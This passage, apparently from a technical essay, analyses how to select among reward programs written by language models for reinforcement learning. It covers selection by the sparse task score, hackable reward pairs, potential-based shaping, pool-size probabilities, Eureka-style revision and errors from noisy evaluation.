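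$$J(\pi_w) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi_w) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi_b) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; J(\pi_b) - 2\varepsilon.$$

The outer steps use the error bound, once for $w$ and once for $b$. The middle step holds because the winner $w$ has a task score at least as high as that of $b$. The winner is therefore within $2\varepsilon$ of the best candidate in the pool.

For example, if every measured success rate is within 5 percentage points of the true rate and the best candidate truly succeeds 90% of the time, the selected candidate succeeds at least 80% of the time. In the worst case, the best candidate is measured at 85% and a candidate with a true rate of 80% is also measured at 85%, so the weaker one can be selected. The error bound $\varepsilon$ depends on the number of evaluation episodes, and with 20 episodes it is not very small.

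The same reasoning would give a guarantee for selection by shaped return if every shaped return equalled the sparse objective plus one common constant, to within $\varepsilon$. In the two-candidate example, the shaped return exceeds the sparse objective by 10 for A and by 0.4 for B, so the best common constant is 5.2 and $\varepsilon$ is 4.8. The winner's success rate would then be guaranteed to lie within $2\varepsilon = 9.6$ of the best, which is uninformative because success rates range from 0 to 1.

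If the candidates include training on the sparse reward alone, the bound implies that the winner is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than an agent trained with no shaping. Including it takes one extra training run, on a program that always returns zero. Urgun and Gungor's archive holds only programs that the language model wrote, so their search would have returned one of those even if sparse training had done better. The omission made no difference in their four kitchens, where the winners all beat the baseline. It would have mattered on two of the nine grid tasks in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, where agents without shaping succeeded more often than agents trained with any of the extra rewards.

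All of this assumes that a reward program cannot alter the score. Whatever a candidate does with the sparse reward during training, the evaluation must take the score directly from the simulator. Researchers have to enforce this separation because a reward program is code that runs alongside the simulator. In the grid study, each generated function can use only basic operations such as absolute values, minimums and maximums.

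The guarantee also covers only the policies the researchers tested. A new agent trained on the winning program may behave differently.

The guarantee also covers only the parts of the winner's behavior that the score measures. A third invented program gives a reward of 0.02 for each of the first 50 forward steps, in a grid where the goal is 20 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that goes straight to the goal receives about 1.18, while one that wanders until the bonus runs out and then enters the goal receives about 1.40. A well-trained agent will therefore wander, but it will still reach the goal every time, so a plain success rate would rate it as highly as the best possible agent.

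The kitchen results may include such a side effect. In Forced Coordination, the first winner delivered more soups than the baseline but also made more invalid deliveries. The reward may have encouraged these, or the agents may simply have been busier. Either way, the score didn't reflect the increase, because invalid deliveries carry no penalty. Selection by the sparse objective removes candidates with distorted rewards only when the distortions reduce the number of soups delivered.

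### Hackable pairs of rewards

How unusual is a shaping reward that can mislead? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the question a precise form. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

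A proxy reward is unhackable if improving a policy by either the proxy or the true reward never makes it worse by the other. An unhackable proxy may still give equal scores to two policies that the true reward ranks differently.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because it never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. It is hard to guess without working through the combinations that a proxy can safely leave out one room but not two.

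Skalse and colleagues prove that, when policies may choose their actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later occasions counting for less. Both returns are therefore linear functions of the same frequencies. Unless the two functions increase in exactly the same direction, or one is constant, some change in the frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. The result also holds among policies that are close to optimal, so better training does not avoid the problem.

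The training loop searches the kind of continuous policy space that the theorem covers, so any shaping reward that changes the ranking of policies at all, even a good one, is hackable with respect to the sparse objective.

Selection, however, compares only the handful of trained policies in a pool. Skalse and colleagues show that, for any finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently, every reward forms an unhackable pair with some other reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. A given program may or may not be such a reward. In the two-candidate example, suppose B's agent takes 25 forward steps per episode. Program A would give it 0.5 + 0.95 = 1.45, far below the 10.05 it gives the circling agent, so program A and the sparse objective are hackable on this pool. Program B would give the circling agent at most 0.45 and B's agent 1.35, ranking them in the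 same order as the sparse objective.

Scoring both agents with program B would thus have picked the right winner, but someone who didn't know the success rates would have had no reason to choose B over A. Selection by shaped return also usually scores each agent with the program it was trained on, so it falls outside the definition, which requires each reward to rank every policy. When candidates are selected by the sparse objective, only estimation error can reverse two of them, and only if they are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other.

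Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice means limiting the set of possible policies or controlling the optimisation. They recommend treating learned rewards as a way to obtain a policy, which people should validate before use. Selecting by the sparse objective fits that advice fairly well. The shaping reward remains as hackable as before, but the final choice is limited to a few policies that researchers have tested on the task.

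The result from Skalse and colleagues is a good reason not to trust a shaped return unchecked, but it doesn't show that ranking by shaped return usually picks the wrong candidate. Their definition of hackability counts a pair of policies even if no learning algorithm would ever move from one to the other, and they say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

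The theorem on hackability leaves one useful exception, a shaping reward that keeps the ranking of policies exactly as it was. Ng and colleagues described how to build one. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that says roughly how promising it is, and pays the agent for the change in potential at each step:

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

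Adding up these payments over an episode of $T$ steps, with the usual discounting, gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

This is a telescoping sum. Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

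In the key-and-door grid, suppose the potential is 0 at the start, 0.2 once the agent holds the key, 0.4 while the door is open and 0 at the end, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The agent receives 0.198 for picking up the key, 0.196 for opening the door and −0.202 for closing it again. Opening and closing the door therefore gives a total slightly below zero, whereas the careless bonus described earlier let an agent collect about 6.9 by doing this repeatedly. At the goal, the agent receives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, because shaping subtracts the reward it gave in advance. Potential-based shaping thus gives the agent part of its reward early, when it helps learning, without adding to the total by the end of the episode.

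The problem that the policy invariance theorem solves is older than language models. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote a 1998 study by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around the starting point. Klassen reduces the case to a row of positions in which each move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. With a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, one move forward and one move back give a net reward of +1, and the agent can repeat them forever. If moving back also subtracts 3, the two moves give a net reward of −2, the same as without the bonus.

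Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the potential must be zero even when an episode ends because time has run out, a requirement that is easy to overlook. Otherwise the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains, and an agent can gain reward by being in a high-potential state when time runs out. If the requirement is met, the guarantee holds however inaccurate the potential is. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which uses a vision language model to supply the potential, adds that the guarantee holds even if the potential changes during training.

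Even if every candidate is potential-based, their shaped returns aren't comparable, because each candidate shifts the return by its own $-\Phi(s_0)$. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, show this on a three-state problem in which the best policy is worth 0.90 without shaping. They tried four potentials, one of them up to 20 times as large as the task's own reward. The same policy was best every time, but its shaped value was 0.90, 0.71, 1.40 or −5.05. Ranking these four rewards by shaped value would mean choosing between identical behaviours based on an arbitrary offset. Adding $\Phi(s_0)$ back would put them on one scale, but if the potentials are zero at the end of the episode, the result is the sparse objective.

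### Why generated code seldom has this form

A language model asked for a reward function will rarely write a discounted difference by chance. It tends to write bonuses for milestones and rewards for being in a good position, as a person would. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* states that its generated rewards don't enforce the discount correction and may include penalties for standing still, so they aren't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. Even a one-time bonus, which the agent can't collect endlessly, can change which route it prefers. In the robot-hand reward from Ma and colleagues, one term rewards how well the object is oriented at every step, so the agent keeps collecting reward by holding a nearly correct pose. Their programs also supply the whole training reward, so there is no separate sparse reward to which a theorem about added rewards could apply. Ng and colleagues also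 proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Ordinary engineering, such as the clipping that Urgun and Gungor use, can also break the potential-based form. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that a potential rises by 1 on each of two steps and then falls by 2 on the third. The rewards are 1, 1 and −2, which sum to zero. If the program's output is limited to between −1 and 1, the last reward becomes −1, and the agent gains 1 each time it repeats the cycle.

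The method of Hounwanou and colleagues is meant to keep the guarantee, but a subtler error breaks it. A language model divides the task into subgoals and scores progress towards the current one, and this score serves as the potential. When the agent completes a subgoal, the published algorithm credits the new state with its score for the old subgoal, then starts the next step from the same state's score for the new subgoal. If those scores are 1 and 0, a bonus of nearly 1 is never cancelled. This contradicts their proof, which assumes that the schedule of subgoals makes no difference. The error is small and can be fixed by scoring each new state against the subgoal that will apply next.

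The guarantee also covers only which policy is best, and an agent with limited training may never get near that policy. Müller and Kudenko tested what should be ideal guidance, a potential equal to the true value of every state, on a 25-by-25 grid. When the agent's initial estimates of its future reward were all 0, it learned quickly. When they were all 1 or all −1, it had still not settled on a solution after 100,000 steps. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists stored past experience, learned value estimates and automatic rescaling of rewards among the features of modern deep reinforcement learning that put conditions on such guarantees.

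Potential-based shaping constrains the reward before training, and selection by the sparse objective tests the result afterwards. A search loop could do both by asking the language model only for $\Phi$, computing the difference in fixed code, and ranking the trained agents by task score. The constraint would rule out agents that circle because circling is the best way to earn their reward. It would also rule out rewards that help a limited agent by changing what it pursues, like the thirst penalty in the experiment by Singh and colleagues. Selection by the sparse objective alone can keep such a reward if it raises the task score.

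## Selection can only choose among the rewards that were written

If every candidate reward trains a poor policy, selection by the sparse objective can only return the least poor candidate, even if the task score is perfectly accurate. The 2ε guarantee has the same limit because it compares the winner with the best candidate in the pool, not with the best reward anyone could have written.

Reward programs written for the same task can differ widely in how well they train a policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of a search on a simulated robot arm that has to press a button. The language model wrote eight programs, all of which ran without errors, and each one trained a policy for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did, so someone who asked for only one program could have gotten either result.

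### The chance that a pool contains a good reward

Call a reward good if the policy trained on it reaches some chosen task score, such as 80% success, and let $q$ be the probability that one draft is good. If the drafts are independent, all $K$ of them miss with probability $(1-q)^K$, so

$$P(\text{at least one good candidate}) = 1 - (1-q)^K.$$

The columns below use pool sizes from studies described earlier. Urgun and Gungor drew four candidates per generation, and Ma and colleagues drew 16 per round and 80 in a full search.

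| Chance that one draft is good | 4 drafts | 16 drafts | 80 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 8% | 28% | 80% |
| 10% | 34% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 76% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

A large pool can make up for a language model that rarely writes a good reward, but not for one that never does. Each extra draft also helps less than the one before. If each draft has a $q = 30\%$ chance of being good, the first four give a 76% chance of at least one good draft, and the next 76 can add only 24 percentage points. The drafts cost little. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* estimates that, in one set of experiments, 466 requests to three language models cost $9.49 in total, or about two cents each. The main cost of a larger pool is the training run each candidate needs.

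When drafts share mistakes, the formula overestimates the chance that at least one is good. Suppose that on half the tasks the language model misreads the task and never writes a good reward, while on the other half each draft is good with probability 0.2. The average $q$ is 0.1, for which the table gives 81% with 16 drafts. The actual chance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁶), or 49%, and more drafts cannot raise it above 50%.

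*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), which studies repeated sampling from language models in general, proves that the formula is an upper bound whenever the chance of success varies in this way. It also shows that when some problems are much harder than others, each halving of the chance of missing can require multiplying the number of samples, whereas with independent draws it takes only a fixed number of extra samples.

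*UpSkill* (2026), a paper on training language models to give more varied answers, suggests thinking in terms of an effective number of attempts. Survey statisticians use the formula $K / (1 + (K-1)\rho)$ for a similar purpose, where $K$ is the sample size and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two members of the sample. With a correlation of 0.2, 16 drafts are equivalent to only four independent ones.

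Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, found that language models frequently write redundant candidate rewards, and that training a policy on every one wastes much of the computation. Before any training, their method compares the terms of each reward with those of the others, by wording and by meaning, and drops candidates made of the same terms. Without this filter, the search needed considerably more training runs to find rewards of similar quality.

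Making the drafts more varied in a useful way is harder. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested two ways to do this while developing its search method, giving the language model a different prompt for each draft in one version and a different persona in another. The different prompts did not change average success on four robot-arm tasks. The personas lowered it by about 16 percentage points, although each figure came from only three or four searches per task.

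Quick checks before training have not raised the quality of the pool much either. The same researchers tested whether each candidate gave more reward to a scripted expert than to a policy acting at random, and all of the roughly 600 candidates passed. Similarity to the benchmark's hand-written reward was also a poor guide, since its correlation with the benchmark score was −0.08 on one set of tasks and 0.08 on another. Ma and colleagues found a few rewards that were negatively correlated with the human-written ones and worked much better. For now, researchers mostly have to train a policy to learn whether a candidate is good.

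### How Eureka searches

Ma and colleagues designed their system, Eureka, to address this problem. In each search, GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs in each of five rounds. Every working program is used to train one policy, and the search returns the program whose policy has the highest fitness score across all rounds.

Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches for each task and kept the best reward program from up to 400 candidates. They then used it to train five new policies and averaged the policies' scores.

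Each new round starts from the best program of the previous round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. A poor round can therefore give the next round a worse starting point, but the better earlier program remains in the final comparison.

The fitness function is usually close to a sparse objective on the 20 tasks for two robot hands. In one task, one hand must throw an object to the other, and the policy scores 1 if the object ends up within 0.03 units of its target and 0 otherwise. Ma and colleagues call all 20 measures binary, but they list a block-pushing task that gives half a point when only the left block arrives. The nine other tasks, from the Isaac Gym simulator, use a mixture of measures. Opening a cabinet is a yes-or-no test, and two object-turning tasks count consecutive successes. A running robot is scored by its progress and a hovering one by its distance from the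 target, which are dense measures. The results on these nine tasks support selection by a measure of the task, but not by a sparse one in particular.

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed expert human rewards on 24 of the 29 tasks (83%). These were all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks. Elsewhere they describe the rewards as matching or exceeding the human rewards on the same 24, so the count appears to include ties. The average improvement was 52% on a scale where training on the fitness function alone scores 0 and training on the human reward scores 1. They capped each task's score at 3 so that a few very large gains would not dominate the average.

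The two-handed tasks also show why a measure can be poor for training but still useful for selection. Yang and colleagues later ran Eureka on these tasks with another language model, DeepSeek-V3. Policies trained on the success measure alone succeeded 5.4% of the time on average, compared with 45.9% for human-written rewards and 46.6% for Eureka's. But once training with a shaping reward has produced some policies that succeed, the same measure can be used to compare policies.

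### What revision adds

Revising is better than writing more first drafts only if it raises $q$ from one round to the next. Suppose each first draft has a 5% chance of being good. Sixteen first drafts contain a good one 56% of the time. If the researchers instead write eight first drafts and then eight revisions of the best one, and each revision has a 20% chance of being good, the chance of getting a good one rises to 1 − 0.95⁸ × 0.8⁸, or 89%. If each revision has only a 1% chance of being good, it falls to 39%.

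There is good reason to expect improvement, since the best program of a round often has useful parts and its training record can show which parts failed. Eureka's summary of this record, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection, lists the value of every reward term and the task score at several points during training. The prompt includes instructions for using the summary. If success stays near zero, the language model should rewrite the whole function. If a term hardly changes, the agent is failing to optimise it, so the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one term is much larger than the others, the model should shrink it.

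Ma and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4 only the task scores. The average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, and it fell further on tasks with more variables. (For this test they averaged over the separate searches instead of taking the best.) The task score was enough to choose a winner in both versions, but it gave GPT-4 too little information to write good successors. The benefit of a breakdown by reward component may not be general, since BIRD found no clear gain from one on its nine tasks.

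Ma and colleagues also compared revision with sampling alone. One version of Eureka sampled 32 first drafts without revising them, while the normal version sampled 16 first drafts and then 16 revisions. The normal version did better on both sets of tasks, and they concluded that the evolutionary search was indispensable.

Later results suggest that conclusion is too strong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* ran Eureka on ten robot-arm tasks, dividing the same total number of candidates into rounds in different ways, from one large round to many rounds of a single candidate. With 16 candidates, the division made no clear difference on seven tasks, but a single round did worst on the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg and moving an object to a target). With 80 candidates, one round of 80 first drafts did about as well as ten rounds of eight, even on the tasks that were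 still difficult.

The formula predicts roughly this. A higher $q$ helps a lot when the pool is small, but 80 drafts can include a good reward without revision if $q$ is a few percent or more. The language model probably matters too. Ma and colleagues used an early version of GPT-4, while the main BIRD experiments used Claude Opus 5, a much newer model whose first drafts are likely to be better.

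Additional rounds also brought diminishing returns in BIRD's comparison of published methods. The researchers suggest that most reward programs are weighted sums and that later rounds mainly adjust the weights. One method, CARD, trains only four policies per search, while the others train 40. It did worse, but by less than the researchers had expected from a tenfold difference in training.

Adjusting weights is something language models do rather badly. When Yang and colleagues examined Eureka's searches on the Isaac Gym tasks, they found that performance got worse during the search in 23% of cases. In three quarters of those, the model had changed only the weights and kept the same terms. On one task it went back and forth between a few settings and never improved. The corresponding figure for their own method is 1%. (They describe both figures as shares of tasks, but there are only nine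 tasks, so the percentages probably count individual runs.)

In their method, the language model proposes the terms of the reward and a numerical optimiser searches for the weights. The optimiser trains a policy for each set of weights and uses the task score to decide what to try next. With the same number of training runs, the method reached 67.5% success on the two-handed tasks against Eureka's 46.6%, and 79.2% against 44.9% on six tasks from another simulator. Performance fell when the language model set the weights instead. A reward with the right terms can therefore still perform badly because of its weights, and a search that tries only one set of weights may discard a good choice of terms.

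### Selection and revision on grid tasks

The key-and-door study, *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, compared selection and revision more directly. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote reward programs under three methods. In the simplest, it wrote one program, and a policy trained on it for 3,000 episodes. In best-of-three selection, it wrote three programs independently. A policy trained on each for 500 episodes in a probe run (a short training run for judging a candidate), and a new policy then trained on the best program for 3,000 episodes. In diagnostic revision, the model wrote one program and revised it up to three times. Before each revision, it received the results of a 500-episode probe run, warnings about suspected faults and a fixed list of common mistakes.

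The three tasks are DoorKey-8×8, the larger key-and-door grid; KeyCorridor, where the agent must search for a key along a corridor of rooms; and UnlockPickup, where it must unlock a door and pick up a box. The table gives success rates averaged over ten random seeds, except for one entry averaged over nine. One column shows a control in which Haiku received the numerical results but no warnings or list of mistakes.

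| Task | One attempt | Best of three | Revision, numbers only | Diagnostic revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 58.3% | 92.3% | 68.6% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 31.2% | 60.1% | 11.5% | 86.7% |
| UnlockPickup | 15.8% | 24.3% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

On DoorKey-8×8, the gain from selection almost exactly matches the formula. The single attempts averaged 58.3% with a standard deviation of 47.3 points, close to the maximum for ten runs with that average, so most programs must have solved the task nearly every time or hardly ever. If 58.3% of programs are good, at least one of three drafts will be good 92.7% of the time, and best-of-three selection reached 92.3%. With ten seeds, some of this agreement is luck, but it suggests that the probe runs usually identified a good program when there was one.

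On UnlockPickup, by contrast, the standard deviation was only 7.8 points, so the programs were all similarly mediocre. Selection found the best one in the pool, but its score was still low. If the programs' scores follow a bell curve, the expected score for the best of three is about 22%, near the observed 24.3%.

Selection required extra training, since the probe runs brought the total to 4,500 episodes. For a fair comparison, the researchers also trained policies on single attempts for 4,500 episodes. On DoorKey-8×8 the success rate was 57.9%, no better than before, so more training did not make up for bad programs. On KeyCorridor it rose from 31.2% to 54.8%, within about five points of best-of-three selection.

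Diagnostic revision averaged higher than selection on two of the three tasks, but ten seeds were too few to establish a difference. The 95% interval for its advantage runs from −3.8 to 21.4 points on DoorKey-8×8, from −2.6 to 54.8 on KeyCorridor and from −7.9 to 6.9 on UnlockPickup.

The revision procedure also never chose among its own versions. It kept a version that succeeded at least 95% of the time in its probe run. If no version reached that rate, it stopped after three revisions and ran the full training on the last version without testing it first. This works well when each version improves on the one before. In one DoorKey-8×8 example, the first program succeeded 29% of the time in its probe run. It gave a small reward at every step while the agent held the key and the door was still closed, which encouraged the agent to wait. Haiku replaced this reward with one for reaching new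 parts of the grid, and success rose to 67%. The next version reached 78%, and the last reached 99% after full training, though part of that final rise must come from the longer training.

The control that gave Haiku only numbers did worse than a single attempt on KeyCorridor and UnlockPickup. Haiku had evidence that the results were poor but no information about the cause, and its revisions apparently made the reward functions worse overall. A selection step that kept the best version so far would have limited the damage. Another control kept the fixed list of common mistakes and removed only the specific warnings. It reached 87.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 70.7% on KeyCorridor. Much of the benefit of revision therefore seems to come from general advice that the researchers could have put in the first prompt.

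### Better prompts and better models

In a second set of experiments, the researchers used a first prompt that explained every action and data field and included the advice on common mistakes. Each revised program started from the same first draft as the single attempt it was compared with. They repeated these experiments with two stronger models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, again with ten seeds.

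| Model and task | Single attempt | After revision | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5, KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5, DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5, KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
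| DeepSeek V4 Pro, KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

Haiku's single attempts were about 21 points better than with the basic prompt on both tasks. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used separate drafts, but the gain is large for a change that needs no extra training. The stronger models did even better. On DoorKey-8×8, DeepSeek's first drafts were so good that neither selection nor revision could improve on them.

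None of the six differences is statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, the test had almost no chance of finding a significant difference, because revision improved the result for four seeds and changed nothing for the other six. The test computes how often random signs would produce a difference as large as the observed one. Four random signs all match with probability 2/16, or 0.125, and the correction multiplies this by six to give 0.75. Revision may well help Opus 5 here, but showing it would take more seeds.

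Haiku's earlier 86.7% on KeyCorridor may have depended on a lucky set of drafts. With a better first prompt, Haiku reached only 46.5% on the same task after revision, and a rerun of the original procedure with five seeds gave 55.2%.

Another control combined selection with revision, as Eureka does. Haiku wrote two programs, the researchers kept the better one by task success and return, and Haiku wrote two revisions of it based only on the numerical results. The best of the four programs then received full training. This control used four programs and 4,500 training episodes, the most that diagnostic revision could use. It reached 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8, against 94.6% for diagnostic revision, and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, against 46.5%. Neither difference is statistically clear, but this simple search was at least competitive with more elaborate feedback, which is encouraging for selection by task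 success.

### When the choice of reward matters

Selection among rewards can only help if the reward makes a difference to the result. To measure this, the researchers took five generated rewards and five random seeds for training, and trained a policy on each of the 25 combinations. If the reward matters most, the five runs of one reward will give similar results and the averages of different rewards will lie far apart. They estimated the variance due to the reward as

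$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{reward}} = \frac{MS_{\text{reward}} - MS_{\text{residual}}}{5}.$$

$MS_{\text{reward}}$ measures how much the averages of the five rewards differ. $MS_{\text{residual}}$ measures the variation that neither the reward nor the seed explains by itself, and subtracting it removes differences that would arise by chance. A similar formula gives the variance due to the seed. The table shows each part as a share of the total, with 95% intervals. Reacher is a simulated arm that has to touch a target, and Hopper is a one-legged robot that has to hop forward.

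| Task | Choice of reward | Training seed | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66–100) | 0% (0–13) | 4% (0–26) |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0–90) | 0% (0–51) | 50% (6–94) |
| Reacher | 19% (0–70) | 23% (0–100) | 57% (0–86) |
| Hopper | 7% (0–63) | 30% (0–81) | 63% (13–93) |

On DoorKey-8×8, nearly all the variation came from which reward the language model had written. A good reward there is good whatever the seed, so it helps to train policies on several rewards and keep the best. The intervals for the other tasks are very wide because five rewards and five seeds are a small sample. The data can't rule out that the choice of reward matters a good deal even on Hopper.

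The share also indicates how much of a winner's lead would survive a new training run. If results follow a bell curve and each candidate has had one run, the winner's expected lead over the pool average in a new run is its original lead multiplied by the reward's share of the variance. At 96% the winner would be expected to keep almost all of its lead, while at 7% a lead of 100 points would be expected to fall to about 7 when a fresh policy was trained on the same reward. Researchers who keep the winning policy as well as the reward would not lose the benefit of a lucky run in this way.

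Hopper seems to have needed more training rather than a better reward. After 1,000 training episodes, its average return was 453 with the simulator's ordinary reward and between 472 and 525 with rewards from the language model. Training on the ordinary reward for 1,600 episodes raised the return to 882.

The learning algorithm also affects how much selection can help. The BIRD researchers chose a weaker algorithm for their robot-arm tasks because a stronger one solved several of them with almost any reasonable reward.

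### Pools without a good candidate

In BlockedUnlockPickup, the agent must move a ball out of the way, fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a box. Every method in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* stayed below 1% success on this task. Single attempts reached 0.7%, diagnostic revision 0.6% and a hand-written reward 0.8%, while agents without shaping never succeeded. Choosing the best of these rewards would still produce an agent that fails more than 99% of the time.

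Ten failed attempts do not prove that the language model can't write a good reward for this task. If 26% of its programs were good, ten in a row would still fail about one time in 20, so the true share could be as high as roughly 26%. If 5% were good, a pool of 16 would contain a good reward more often than not. But the hand-written reward also failed, which suggests that the problem lies elsewhere, perhaps in the 3,000 training episodes or in the learning algorithm, and a larger pool wouldn't fix either of those.

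FourRooms has a different problem. The agent only has to find a goal somewhere in four connected rooms, and the extra rewards made it less likely to succeed. Agents succeeded 27.2% of the time without shaping, 19.9% with single attempts, 23.3% with diagnostic revision and 17.7% with the hand-written reward. If the scores of single attempts follow a bell curve, the expected best of three is only about 25%. In LavaGap, where the agent has to cross a strip of lava through a gap, a single attempt lowered success from 64.4% to 38.2%.

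FourRooms and LavaGap are the two grid tasks where a candidate with no shaping would normally have won, which is a good reason to include one in every pool. It is also unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the generated programs, because the language model's misunderstandings don't affect it. On DoorKey-8×8, where its success rate is 2.3%, it would normally lose, so including it would do no harm.

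If a human-written reward exists, it belongs in the pool for the same reason. On DoorKey-8×8, the human-written reward succeeded every time, and none of Haiku's methods did. Ma and colleagues went further and started Eureka from the human reward on several of the two-handed tasks. The resulting rewards outperformed both the human reward and standard Eureka on every task tested, including those where the human reward was poor.

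However, the candidate without shaping often learns slowly at first, so a probe run that is too short can eliminate it on a task that it would have won.

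## Errors in the score: few trials, ties and short training runs

The task score is an estimate of the sparse objective, so the candidate with the highest score is not always the best one. The 2ε bound holds for errors of any size but is useful only if the errors are small.

### The winner's score is usually too high

Suppose a pool contains 16 equally good reward candidates, and every trained policy succeeds in half of its episodes in the long run. Each policy gets 20 test episodes. The standard error of each measured success rate, which is the typical size of its error, is

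$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\,(1-0.5)}{20}} \approx 0.11.$$

By luck, some policies will succeed 13 or 14 times and others only 7 or 8. Picking the highest score therefore tends to pick the luckiest policy, which is called selection bias. The best of 16 such scores is on average about 1.77 standard errors above the true rate, so the winner appears to succeed about 70% of the time. Its expected score in another 20 episodes would still be 50%.

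The choice itself does no harm here, because any other candidate would have been just as good, but it is misleading to compare the winner's 70% with the score of a baseline that had only one chance to be lucky. A baseline that also truly succeeds half the time would seem 20 points worse. With 80 candidates, the winner would appear to succeed about 76% of the time. Running more test episodes reduces the effect. With 16 candidates, the winner's apparent success rate falls to about 59% with 100 episodes each and 54% with 500.

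Noise can also make a worse candidate win. If one policy has a true success rate of 60% and another 50%, the worse policy scores higher in about 21% of tests with 20 episodes per policy, and the two tie in another 10%. With 200 episodes per policy, the worse one scores higher only about 2% of the time.

The 2ε bound requires ε to be at least as large as the error in every candidate's score. With 16 candidates and 20 episodes each, ε must be about 0.33 for this to hold with 95% confidence, so the bound only guarantees that the winner is within 66 percentage points of the best candidate. An ε of 0.05 would require about 870 episodes per candidate, more than the 500 episodes of a whole probe run in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. The usual loss is much smaller than the bound allows, because noise rarely reverses the order of two candidates whose true scores are far apart.

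### When every candidate scores zero

Sparse scores are especially prone to ties on hard tasks. A policy with a true success rate of 1% has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of recording no successes in 20 episodes. If the other 15 policies in the pool never succeed, there is the same chance that all 16 scores will be zero, so the scores don't distinguish the promising candidate from the rest. About 300 episodes are needed for a 95% chance of seeing that policy succeed at least once.

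Rates this low do occur. In MultiRoom-N6, a grid task in which the agent must cross six rooms, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* reports 0.5% success for single attempts at a reward and no success without shaping. Wu and colleagues tested three training methods, with three seeds each, on a cube-stacking task with a simulated robot arm. The average peak success scores were 0.0000, 0.0001 and 0.0028. They treated the result as a failure of every method and didn't rank them.

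If the search code uses Python's built-in max function, it breaks a tie by keeping whichever candidate comes first in the list, so the order in which the language model wrote the programs decides the winner. Breaking ties by shaped return would bring back the problem of incomparable scales. Running more episodes for the tied candidates is safer, as is counting some intermediate event in the same way for all of them, such as how often the agent opens the door. That count is also a proxy, and a policy that opens the door often may never reach the goal, so the search should use the count only when sparse scores are tied.

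Ties at the top are less of a problem. In a ball-balancing task that Wu and colleagues also tried, all three methods scored the maximum of 499 in every run, so by that measure the choice of method made no difference.

### Repeating the training run

More test episodes give a better estimate of one policy, but they don't show how another policy trained on the same reward would do. If a researcher trains $m$ policies on a candidate and tests each for $n$ episodes, the variance of the average score is roughly

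$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{m} + \frac{p(1-p)}{mn},$$

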